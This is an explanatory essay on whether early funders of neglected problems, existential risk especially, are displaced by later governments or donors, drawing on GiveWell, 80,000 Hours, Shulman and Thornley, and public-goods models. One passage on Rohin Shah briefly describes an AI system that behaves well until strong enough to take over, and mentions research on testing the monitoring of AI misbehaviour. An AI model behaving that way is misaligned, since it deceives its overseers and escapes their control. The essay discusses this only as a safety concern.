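# Are early actors on neglected problems displaced by later ones? Expected entry, warning events and existential risk work

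## What does it mean for an early actor to be displaced?

Displacement is the loss of an early actor's effect when others take up the same problem later. An early actor is a person, charity or agency that works on a problem while few others do. A later actor is a government, firm or richer funder that begins substantial work on it afterwards. If the later actor would have done the same work anyway, or does less because the early actor has already done it, the early actor has achieved less than it seems. People who work on neglected problems have to account for this because many of them expect later actors to arrive with far more money, especially after an alarming event. Economists, philosophers and charity evaluators have written about parts of the question under names such as crowding out, fungibility and replaceability.

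Suppose that in 2030 a charity spends $10 million on a network that tests a country's sewage for new viruses. Without the charity, the government would have built the same network in 2040 at the same price. How much has the charity achieved?

Suppose that no dangerous virus reaches the country before 2040. In 2041 the country has a sewage network, as it would have had anyway, and the treasury is $10 million better off. This is replacement, the outcome most people fear when they worry about later actors. The charity has in effect given the treasury that money, and the good it has done is whatever the treasury bought with it.

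Suppose instead that an outbreak starts in 2034 and the network catches it. The charity has then brought the result forward, and it can take credit for ten years of cover but not for the decades of service after 2040. Discoveries work the same way. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley found it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this example to separate a discovery's influence, which was huge in this case, from the value of one person having made it, which depends on how much longer everyone else would have taken (about two years, on these dates).

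The charity may also change what the government does. Perhaps a health minister visits the network in 2032 and pays for one three times the size the following year. The charity has then drawn others in. Or perhaps the government arrives in 2040, on schedule, and builds a better network because it can use the charity's ten years of data, its trained technicians and a design whose faults the charity has already found. The charity has then improved the later work. In both cases, the government's arrival adds to what the charity achieved.

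Substitute work is early work that later actors would otherwise do. Preparatory work leads them to start sooner, with more resources or with better plans. A project often includes both. The charity's pipes and sensors substitute for the government's, while its operating manual is preparatory work.

In a fifth outcome, newcomers take over the early actor's staff, agenda or influence. People also call this displacement, although it is a different sort of loss. For example, the government hires the charity's technicians, moves the network to the agriculture ministry and uses it to monitor cattle disease. The sensors still run, and the charity may still exist. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis calls one form of this "movement capture", in which private funders use their money to shape the agenda of an organisation that badly needs it. According to her paper *The Price of Civil Rights*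 (2019), the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) spent its first decades chiefly fighting lynching and mob violence in the United States, but by 1925 it was severely short of money. A foundation called the Garland Fund then tied the largest donation the NAACP had ever received to education, and after 1930 the organisation turned to its campaign against segregated schools.

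That campaign is now celebrated, but Francis is describing the loss of the earlier one. The archives of both organisations, including the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940, provide good evidence that the funder pushed for the change. It is harder to know whether the NAACP could have kept up its first campaign without a large donor.

A field can drift like this without anyone pushing it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that new research money might go mostly to the minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods.

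### What would have happened otherwise

All of these outcomes rest on counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens when someone acts and what would have happened if they had not. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so most of that £1,000 would probably have gone to another charity eventually. The fundraiser's counterfactual impact is therefore the difference between the good the two charities would do with the money, and it is negative if the other charity would have done more. 80,000 Hours adds that in crowded fields, someone else is more likely to have done the same work soon afterwards.

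Crowding out happens when one actor's contribution causes another to contribute less, and crowding in when it causes another to contribute more. *The fungibility question* (2024), by GiveWell, which evaluates and funds health charities, explains both with a wedding list. A guest who buys the toaster stops anyone else from buying it. Guests who buy six of the twelve place settings give the others a reason to complete the set. GiveWell then applies the toaster example to a hypothetical $10 million vaccination grant. If the government would have paid for the vaccines itself, the grant frees $10 million of public money and effectively funds the government's next priority.

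The same article gives real estimates for a programme that provides children with preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It also estimated that money left with one of those funders, the Global Fund, does about 14% as much good as the drug programme. A rough calculation from these figures values a donated dollar at about 83 cents in Sokoto, where it keeps its full value 80% of the time and 14% of its value the rest of the time, and about 44 cents in Togo. GiveWell's final figures are further apart, with the programme at around 30 times the value of handing out cash for Sokoto and 11 times for Togo, because the two places differ in more than the likelihood of another funder.

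A GiveWell staff member, replying to a reader, called these percentages "necessarily subjective guesses", though GiveWell has sometimes checked how often programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. Still, even a 65% chance of replacement left nearly half the value in place. An early actor's contribution loses all its value only if replacement is certain and the freed money does no good.

When an early actor crowds in other money, we also have to subtract what that money would otherwise have done. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets and the Gates Foundation, as a result, adds $400,000. The Against Malaria Foundation's impact is then $1.4 million of nets minus whatever the Gates Foundation would have done with its $400,000. If that other use was half as good as nets, the impact is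 worth $1.2 million of nets. An early actor who draws in a government can easily forget this step and claim the government's whole budget as a gain. Economists have a formal theory of how far one giver's money cancels another's, but this example is enough to show the principle.

### Counting money that has not arrived yet

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. It matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each added unit of work achieves less than the one before. Smallpox was one of these better opportunities. Its symptoms were distinctive, the vaccine worked well and needed no refrigeration, and eradication cost about $1.6 billion in today's money. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, puts that at $27 or less for each life saved. Polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive.

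80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* suggests that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources achieves about the same amount. Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million, and an extra dollar is worth a hundred times more in the first case. This is why early actors look for empty fields. But 80,000 Hours points out that neglect is a useful guide only when others stay away for bad reasons, and they may have good ones. Many scientists, for example, avoid studying ageing because they think the problem is very hard.

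A measure of neglectedness should include the resources a problem could receive before someone must solve it, weighted by how likely they are to come. The usual measure counts only current spending, which can be badly wrong for a problem with a distant deadline. Say that early actors spend $10 million a year on some risk, starting in 2030, and that the world has until 2050 to deal with it. They will spend $200 million in total. If a government adds $1 billion a year from 2040, the total becomes $10.2 billion. With logarithmic returns, an extra dollar then achieves about one fiftieth of what it would have achieved without the government, so someone who looked only at the 2030 budget would have thought the problem about fifty times more neglected than it was. 80,000 Hours recommends considering future resources but admits it has no general method for doing so.

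The date the danger arrives matters as much as the amount the government spends. If the danger arrives in 2039 rather than 2050, the government's billions come too late, and the problem was as neglected as it looked.

The sum also treats a dollar spent in 2031 as equivalent to one spent in 2045, though they often aren't. Some jobs, such as training a generation of researchers, take a long time whatever the budget. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the benefit of much existential risk work depends greatly on when it happens. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives an argument for acting on near dangers first, because only people alive now can act now, while others can deal with later dangers later. It adds that building capacity today might increase the total effort eventually devoted to the problem.

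That last possibility can outweigh the rest of the calculation. The one-fiftieth figure takes the government's $10 billion as fixed. If $10 million of early work raises the chance of that $10 billion arriving by one percentage point, it brings in $100 million on average, ten times its cost. The same forecast of a rich later actor that makes substitute work look poor therefore makes preparatory work look very good. Much depends on whether early work can move a government's decision by a percentage point, and people can easily assert an effect that small without being able to check it.

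### Why existential risk is a special case

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A ten-year dictatorship over a continent would be horrible but not existential, because people could recover from it. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be existential, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists one among the possible results of advanced AI.

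Societies learn to prevent most dangers by being harmed by them. After a river floods a town, the town builds a wall, so anyone who argued for the wall before the flood can be fairly sure that the council would eventually have built it anyway. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, because it leaves nobody in a position to do better next time. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, says that these risks demand "foresight rather than trial and error". Governments and firms therefore have to be persuaded to act by arguments or by smaller events.

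A warning event, also called a "warning shot" or "warning shock", is a visible event, short of the feared catastrophe, that makes people notice a risk they had ignored. Some risks produce them naturally. Small meteors hit the Earth far more often than large ones, and Bostrom noted that they help scientists estimate the probability of a big impact. He wrote in 2002 that most of the serious existential risks had no precedent of any kind. He later conceded that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might one day boost efforts to reduce existential risk, but called it the worst possible way to focus people's minds.

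A warning event may also fail to make people more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. In the model, a limited disaster does little to slow the race unless it leads to something that changes the competitors' payoffs, such as legal liability for harm. The disaster can even speed up the race if each competitor thinks winning is worth more to itself than to its rival. This prediction is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to assume that a frightening event will lead to a useful response.

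The town's early campaigner can expect to be overtaken, because the flood will prompt the council to act. But if an existential risk gives no warning, and argument alone persuades nobody, no later actors will arrive to displace the early ones. If a warning comes in good time, later actors may do nearly everything the early ones had planned, with a hundred times the budget. Someone deciding what to work on today does not know which of these will happen, so they need to ask both whether others will come and what early work is worth if they do.

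## Will others enter a neglected area without being pushed?

Many predicted disasters never happen because people act to prevent them. In 2016 the researcher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can foresee, a mistake he called "sleepwalk bias". If he is right, early actors on a neglected problem should expect others to join them, and should suspect that others would have done some of their work anyway.

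Schubert's first example is Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to head off a bloody revolution. Others forecast environmental collapse and the exhaustion of natural resources. In the 1990s many people feared the "Y2K" bug, which threatened to make computers fail in 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Schubert thought that most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

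He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do to stop it. People also confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts, so a warning that leads people to prevent a problem looks like a failed prediction.

The second cause makes the examples weaker evidence that others will come unprompted. Programmers warned about two-digit years long before most firms acted. Schubert himself suspected that gloomy predictions sometimes prove false because they spur people to act. So some of these disasters were averted because people responded to warnings, and whoever gave those warnings was probably an early actor.

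Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, and that other reasons could outweigh it. He allowed that people who study existential risk may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He warned that optimism can also be self-defeating, if people relax because they expect a rescue.

The cartoonist Scott Adams has made a much bolder claim, that humanity always averts slow-moving disasters it can see coming. Critics easily found exceptions. People foresaw the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and the loss of North America's chestnut trees, but did not prevent them. Climate change is under way despite decades of warnings. Some of the successes Adams cites are also doubtful. Malthus said that population would outrun food if it grew without limit, and he described checks, such as late marriage, that could prevent this. The Cold War ended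 without a nuclear war, but there were several close calls, and the peaceful collapse of the Soviet Union surprised almost everyone.

Both lists are hand-picked. Measuring the bias is hard, because someone would have to collect a representative sample of old warnings and check what became of each. Even that sample could not include an extinction. Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to distrust a forecast in which nobody reacts to anything, but we can't use it to predict who will react to a particular danger, or when.

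### Would AI developers fix the problems themselves?

In 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument about AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave an "extremely rough" guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called this figure unusually large.

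Shah's main reason was that AI would probably improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail fatally, and researchers would learn from these failures and correct the cause. He also thought developers had good reason to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He cited as a precedent the large amount of research that followed once someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly.

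Developers kept releasing unfair systems while that research went on, and Shah thought they were right to, since the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent therefore shows only that researchers enter a field after a problem appears, but a potentially fatal flaw might also require firms to hold a product back.

Critics also doubted that engineers would fix the causes of problems rather than just the symptoms. Uber's experimental self-driving system raised false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Uber responded by making the system wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking. This dealt with the needless braking but didn't make the system any better at telling real hazards from false ones.

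Soon after the interview, Shah grew less hopeful about races between developers after talking with AI governance researchers, though he remained optimistic overall. Even the original estimate, taken at face value, left a 10% chance of extinction from one kind of AI failure, which is still a high risk.

Shah, who now leads the team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that he still thought catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals was plausible but not the default, and that people would see many of the problems in advance and deal with them. He was more explicit than before about the weak point in this view, which is that safety methods that work while AI systems are too weak to take over must keep working once they are strong enough. A system that knows about this change might behave well until it can take over. He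 also said that the good behaviour of current models is not much evidence about this, because the problems that first worried him have not yet arisen.

Shah's account of how companies behave matters even more here. He says a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it speaks, and a change that helps with one can unexpectedly harm another. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. According to a summary by the interview's host, Robert Wiblin, Shah advises outsiders to treat AI companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile, to spell out exactly what the company needs to do, and to show that nothing else will break.

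So in this case the later actor has arrived but still needs pushing. Shah gives an example of outside work that influenced DeepMind. The company had always planned to monitor its AI systems for misbehaviour, but he credits Redwood Research, an independent group, with better ways of testing whether the monitoring works. Redwood's work was preparatory in the sense used here, since DeepMind would have done the monitoring anyway but did it differently because of Redwood.

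Shah expects technical safety research to speed up along with the rest of AI research, since the same AI systems can do both. He doubts that governance will keep up. Paul Christiano, whom AI Impacts also interviewed for its 2019 series on reasons for optimism, warned in a set of lectures in 2026 that AI would probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028, 80,000 Hours reports. Shah's 2019 argument relied on having time between the first small failures and the last one. If Christiano is right, that time may be much shorter than Shah assumed.

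### Why seeing the danger may not be enough

Shah's argument relies on the shared interest everyone has in avoiding extinction. But people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. The captains in a fishing fleet may all see that the fish are running out, and they would all be better off if they all held back. But a captain who stays in port alone loses a season's income and saves very few fish, because the other boats catch them instead. Economists call this a collective action problem or social dilemma.

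"If the problem is real, others will deal with it" is bad advice in such a case, because the captains need a quota and someone to enforce it, rather than a better forecast.

Governments can face the same difficulty. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) gives the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point over a decade. On the paper's cautious figures, this would be worth about $646 billion to the United States, so the country would lose money by paying for it alone. A group of countries could all benefit by splitting the bill, but each would gain more if the others paid.

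Shulman and Thornley point out that, other things being equal, the actors who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to run the risk. If ten AI companies each estimate the danger of releasing a powerful system, nine might decide to wait while the tenth, which has the lowest estimate, goes ahead. Shah's argument supports expecting caution from the average company, but in this case the caution of the least careful company matters more. That company's owners would also collect much of the profit if the release went well, while the rest of the world would share the loss if it didn't.

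But a social dilemma doesn't always prevent entry. A reply to *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* compares reducing existential risk to building a lighthouse rather than sharing a fishery. One ship's use of the light leaves no less for others, and the owner can't easily charge for it, so there is no market price to show how much light people would pay for. A shipping company that owns half the boats on the coast may still build the lighthouse, even though other ships will use the light for free, because avoiding wrecks would save the company more than the lighthouse costs.

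The United States is rich enough to pay for many safeguards for its own benefit, even if other countries contribute nothing. If a safeguard costs less than it is worth to Americans, the dilemma between countries can't explain why nobody has bought it.

### What governments have reason to buy

Shulman and Thornley try to show that such safeguards exist, using the methods American agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war) into a total risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car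 accident.

They then list things the government could fund, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The itemised costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, nearly all of it for pandemics, and they round this up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

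A global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. The Department of Transportation values a life saved at between about $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and the government discounts it at 7% a year, the highest rate its agencies use, its present value is $646 billion.

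These assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which raises the benefits to more than five times the cost. Also using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate raises them to more than 20 times the cost. The case doesn't depend on concern for future generations, because about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

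Most of the uncertainty is in the estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as plausible. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On the harsh assumptions, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600, and with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate, in about one in 4,000. If it would prevent a catastrophe in only one world in 10,000, it doesn't break even on either set of assumptions.

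Their argument about ordinary pandemics is less speculative. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the package costs.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the government hasn't bought it because of a social dilemma among citizens rather than countries. Many people would benefit from a safer world, but a person who campaigns for one bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. Politicians gain little by addressing a danger few voters have heard of. People also seem to misjudge their own influence. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (2024) reports that people often see joint action on a large problem as worthwhile but individual action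 as pointless, even when the ratio of expected costs to benefits is the same.

A safeguard can therefore be well worth its cost to the government and still be neglected for decades. Early actors who see this are right that a later actor *should* pay for it, but that is a poor guide to whether one will.

### What a well-run government would still leave undone

If governments did start to weigh these dangers properly, would early actors still have anything to do? Three chapters of *Essays on Longtermism* bear on this question, including one by Shulman and Thornley. The collection's editors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), describe longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

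The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden model this question in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, first published as a working paper in 2023. In their model, policymakers divide a fixed budget among efforts to prevent several possible disasters. Spending more on preventing a disaster makes it less likely, with diminishing returns. The policymakers care only about people alive today, so they move money to wherever it saves the most of those lives per dollar, until the last dollar spent on each disaster saves the same number.

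In symbols, let U₀ be the number of people alive today if nothing goes wrong, and Uᵢ the number left after disaster i. If spending mᵢ on the disaster gives it a probability Cᵢ(mᵢ), the policymakers settle where

C′ᵢ(mᵢ)(Uᵢ − U₀) = λ

for every disaster, with the same λ each time. C′ᵢ is the change in probability that one more dollar brings. It is negative, and so is the loss in the second bracket, which makes λ positive.

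Now add a donor with a small budget who cares about everyone who will ever live. Write W for that total, as U stands for the present population. An extra dollar against disaster i is worth C′ᵢ(mᵢ)(Wᵢ − W₀) to the donor. Substituting from the first equation gives

λ × (Wᵢ − W₀) / (Uᵢ − U₀).

Since λ is the same for every disaster, the donor only has to compare the fractions, which Alexandrie and Eden call long-term value ratios. Each ratio is the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in the disaster, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost.

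Suppose a plague would kill 30% of people now, but humanity would recover, so the total number of people who ever live would fall by only 0.3%. The ratio of the second loss to the first is 0.01. For extinction in the near future, the loss is 100% by both measures, so the ratio is 1. Since the policymakers' last dollar did equally well against both threats by their own count, the donor's dollar does a hundred times as much good against extinction as against the plague.

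The important factor in the model is how much of the loss policymakers ignore. They may already spend heavily on preventing extinction, simply because it would kill everyone alive. If governments behave this way, an early actor who picks the deadliest danger is wrong to assume that they must be neglecting it.

Preventing extinction isn't always the donor's best choice either. Its advantage over preventing the plague came from assuming that the population would recover from the plague. Whether it does depends on how many children the survivors have. In Malthus's theory, natural resources limit the population, so the survivors, who have more land each, have more children until the population recovers. If social custom fixes family size, the population may never catch up. In a standard economic model by Gary Becker and Robert Barro, some shocks permanently reduce the population by a larger proportion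 than the initial loss.

Alexandrie and Eden's simplest case is a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion. If a war kills half the population and wrecks half the factories, farms and houses, each survivor has as much to work with as before. In a model where economic conditions determine family size, survivors then have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the population stays at half of what it would have been. The ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

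The formula works only for disasters on which policymakers already spend something, so an early actor can't apply it to a danger that policymakers ignore completely. Alexandrie and Eden also acknowledge that they leave out how policymakers might react to the donor's spending, and displacement depends on that reaction. They suggest that this reaction may matter less if the donor campaigns for governments to move their money instead of paying for the work directly.

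Alexandrie and Eden's model of a competent government that cares only about the present also conflicts with what Shulman and Thornley found. At the most cautious estimate, Shulman and Thornley's package saves an American life for about $2.2 million, while the Department of Transportation accepts measures that cost several times as much per life saved. A government that had equalised returns across its spending would not leave such a gap. The actual government they describe often fails even at serving the present.

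Early actors' risk of being replaced depends partly on why the work is neglected. Some work goes unfunded because governments have failed to fund what is already in their citizens' interest. A new minister or a frightening event could change that quickly, so early actors who do this work themselves may only make it happen sooner. Other work is neglected because most of its benefits go to people who don't yet exist. Better government alone wouldn't fix that, so early actors who do this work are less likely to be replaced.

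Refuges, well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, are the clearest example of the second kind. They would save few of the people alive today, so they count for little in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should still fund them if citizens want them for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough for extensive refuges. They think longtermists can increase citizens' willingness to pay by argument, and they cite a survey in which the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences.

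They also expect the second gap to be small once governments have closed the first, partly because safeguards overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. If an early actor's programme to make research safer halves the first probability, it removes half a percentage point of risk. If the government has already built a detection network that halves the second, the same programme removes only a quarter of a point, so it has lost half its value even though nobody has copied it.

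In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) are much less sure how soon the opportunities would run out. They take current spending on existential risk to be about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of world output, and assume logarithmic returns both to this spending and to ordinary consumption. The right level of spending then depends on how much good the next dollar does today. If it does ten times as much good as giving the dollar to someone in extreme poverty, the world should raise its spending to just under 0.25% of output, or about $250 billion a year. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the right share is about 71%.

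The philosophers think reasonable people hold views at both ends of this range, because estimates of how many people could live in the future differ by tens of orders of magnitude. They also say the evidence for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive. If the low figure is right, a few large governments could use up the best opportunities for an early actor, but if the high figure is right, there would be plenty left to do even after an enormous increase in public spending.

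Greaves and Tarsney observe that governments and large donors already give a lot of attention to work that reduces existential risk indirectly, such as improving education or preventing wars between great powers. This is partly because much of that work also benefits people now. Long-range forecasting and health systems in poor countries are among the exceptions. But if work would greatly benefit today's voters, an early actor should probably expect others to have noticed too.

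### Five conditions for entry

Schubert later added that whether people sleepwalk into a disaster depends on whether they can see it in time and do anything about it. The arguments above suggest that others are more likely to enter unprompted if the harm is visible, some organisation suffers from it, someone knows a remedy, there is enough time, and no strong interest stands in the way.

Road accidents meet the condition of *visible harm*. They kill about 41,000 people a year in the United States, everyone knows what a crash looks like, and a government department puts a dollar value on each life it can save. But no event has ever killed five billion people, so Shulman and Thornley had no past frequency from which to calculate the risk. If their estimate is right, the danger to Americans from global catastrophes is about ten times the danger from cars, but most Americans never think about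 it.

The Y2K bug largely met the second condition, *an organisation that bears the cost*. A bank whose computers failed would have lost its own customers, so it had a reason to pay for repairs whatever other banks did. (People still argue about how much would have broken without the repairs.) The fisheries did not meet this condition, because the fish belonged to nobody and no single fleet could save them by fishing less.

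Smallpox had a vaccine, so governments could see what they were paying for. There was no known remedy for the disease that killed North American chestnuts, so people could not save them. Later actors can still enter an area without a known remedy by paying for research, as AI companies do, but research is harder to budget for than vaccine doses. The National Science Foundation's grants for AI safety research, which Shulman and Thornley welcomed as a promising step, came to $20 million.

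With oil, there was enough time to respond. For decades people forecast that the world would soon run out, and companies kept finding more. If AI begins to speed up its own development, as Christiano and Shah both think it could, regulators might have to respond within months to changes that would once have taken years. Shah's doubts about governance concern this lack of time.

Asteroid defence faces *no strong opposing interest*, because no industry makes money from asteroid impacts. Action on climate change faces strong opposition because fossil fuel companies stand to lose from it, and parts of the industry have played down the warnings. AI developers may have even more to gain by going ahead, although, unlike oil executives, they could expect to die in the worst outcome themselves.

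These cases illustrate the conditions but can't prove them, since it is easy to choose examples that fit. Pandemic preparedness is a harder test, and the conditions don't clearly predict what happened. COVID-19 made the harm obvious, the American government bore enormous costs, remedies with known costs were available, and no industry profits from having more pandemics. Yet Shulman and Thornley report that American spending on preventing the next pandemic has grown little since 2019, when the country spent about $3 billion on biosecurity. The Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion for prevention, but Congress dropped the money when it turned the bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

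A likely explanation is that the second condition is too broad. It should require that the people making the decision will suffer the consequences themselves. A pandemic harms the whole country, but the politicians who set this year's budget will probably have left office before the next one, and nobody will credit them for an outbreak that doesn't happen. Few existential risks meet this stricter condition.

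People can also enter a neglected area when most of the conditions aren't met. According to Shah, DeepMind was founded partly out of concern about safety, and it funded a safety team well before he joined. Nothing forced it to, and its founders didn't wait for a disaster to convince them. An early actor can sometimes supply a missing condition too, by finding a remedy, estimating its cost, or persuading several governments to share that cost. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to begin with visibility, by spending their own time and money on making voters and politicians notice the danger.

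## How much early work does later funding cancel?

If a government or a richer funder enters a field, it can cancel early work in two ways. It may spend less because part of the job is already done. The early actor may also do less from the start because it expects the newcomer. Economists have studied both reactions since the 1980s as part of the theory of public goods, which, like lighthouses, benefit people whether or not they helped pay for them.

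### When gifts cancel exactly

Peter Warr (1983) and Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian (1986) showed that moving income from one contributor to another can leave the total amount of a public good unchanged, because the contributor who loses a dollar gives a dollar less and the one who gains it gives a dollar more.

A tax can have the same effect. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and wants to divide the available money equally between a sewage network and a museum, so it spends $5 million on each. It cares how big the network is but not who pays for it. The government now taxes the foundation $2 million and spends the money on the network. The foundation's remaining $8 million and the government's $2 million still add up to $10 million, so the foundation still wants a $5 million network. It therefore gives $3 million, and total spending on the network stays the same.

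*Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (Heutel 2009) gives the general argument. Someone with income y who pays a tax τ and makes a gift g has y − τ − g left to spend, while the public good receives τ + g. Both amounts depend only on the sum of the tax and the gift, so the giver chooses that sum, and each extra dollar of tax reduces the gift by one dollar (dg/dτ = −1).

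Heutel points out that the argument also works in reverse. If a donor gives an extra dollar, a government that had already chosen the best plan for its citizens can restore that plan by cutting the donor's tax by a dollar. Few governments adjust taxes so finely, but a health ministry can shift its own money, as in GiveWell's vaccination example. Heutel notes that many people worry that large grants from donors such as the Gates Foundation have led local governments to shift their own money in this way.

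Tax-funded spending displaces private giving dollar for dollar only under strong assumptions. Givers must care only about total funding, and a dollar must achieve the same amount whoever spends it. Everyone who pays the tax must also have already been giving at least as much as they are taxed. This last assumption is clearly false for a neglected problem, because nearly all the money from a national tax comes from people who were giving nothing and so cannot give less.

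That money comes from outside the foundation. If $2 million arrives from other people's taxes, the foundation in effect has $12 million to divide and wants $6 million of it to go to the network. It cuts its own gift from $5 million to $4 million, so the newcomer's $2 million raises the network's total by $1 million. In this case, even a giver who takes no pleasure in giving and cares only about results would offset just half of the new money.

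### When one giver goes first

These results assume that everyone gives at the same time, but early and later actors do not. In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1990 draft, published in 1994), Varian asked what happens when one giver commits money before the other decides.

Each giver in the model values the good at u(G), which rises with the total amount G but with diminishing returns. It also values the money it keeps at face value. A lone giver would keep giving until one more dollar's worth of the good was worth exactly a dollar to it, so that u′(G) = 1. If u(G) = a·ln(G), then u′(G) = a/G and the giver stops at G = a.

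Suppose two donors would give 4 and 3 if each were the only donor. If they give at the same time, the keener donor gives 4 and the other gives nothing. The other has no reason to add to a total of 4, and if it did give something, the keener donor would give less.

Now suppose the keener giver goes first. The other will top up any smaller total to 3, so if the keener giver provides 1, the other adds 2. Any gift up to 3 therefore only saves the other giver money. This leaves the keener giver two sensible choices. It can give nothing and enjoy a total of 3, which is worth 4·ln(3), or about 4.4, or it can pay for 4 by itself, which is worth 4·ln(4) − 4, or about 1.5. It therefore gives nothing, and the total is 3 instead of 4.

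If the follower would provide less than about 1.5 alone, the keener giver is better off paying for everything. If the less keen giver goes first, it gives nothing and the keener one provides 4, the same as when they give at the same time. Giving in turn can therefore lower the total but never raise it. Varian also shows that if the two could bid for the right to go first, the one who values the good less would bid more, because it can exploit a more generous partner.

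The later funder may be the keener giver in this sense. A government that acts for 50 million people, for example, may want a far larger sewage network than any charity could pay for. If the charity is sure that the government will fund the network, it can keep its money and the country will still get the same one. Keeping its money lowers the total only when the early actor wants more than the later one does. This could easily happen with existential risk, because a donor who counts future generations may want much more protection than a government that counts only voters.

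The loss also depends on the early actor giving only once. Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009), in *Seeds to Succeed*, cite earlier work by Vesterlund showing that if the first giver can come back and add more, the predicted total is the same as when both give together. A charity that keeps its money in reserve could do this, provided the danger waits. (Philip Trammell has modelled a related contest between patient and impatient funders, who can spread their spending over time.)

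### When nobody knows whether help will come

An early actor is rarely sure how much a later one will provide. Varian's model extends easily to this case. Let t be the total that the later actor would provide if the early actor gave nothing, and let F(g) be the probability that t is less than the early actor's gift g.

If t turns out to be larger than g, the later actor tops up the total to t, and the early gift has only saved it money. If t is smaller, the later actor adds nothing and the total is g. The early actor's expected payoff is

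V(g) = u(g)·F(g) + ∫ u(t)·f(t) dt − g,

where f is the probability density of t and the integral covers every t above g. Now raise g slightly. The value of the good rises by u′(g) in the cases where the later actor would have supplied less, which have probability F(g). A few cases also move from one side of the line to the other, but in those the total is about g either way, so the change cancels out. The dollar itself is gone for certain. The marginal gain is therefore

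V′(g) = u′(g)·F(g) − 1.

An early actor would give until u′(g) = 1 if it were the only funder. If others might also give, it multiplies the benefit of its gift by the probability that the gift will matter.

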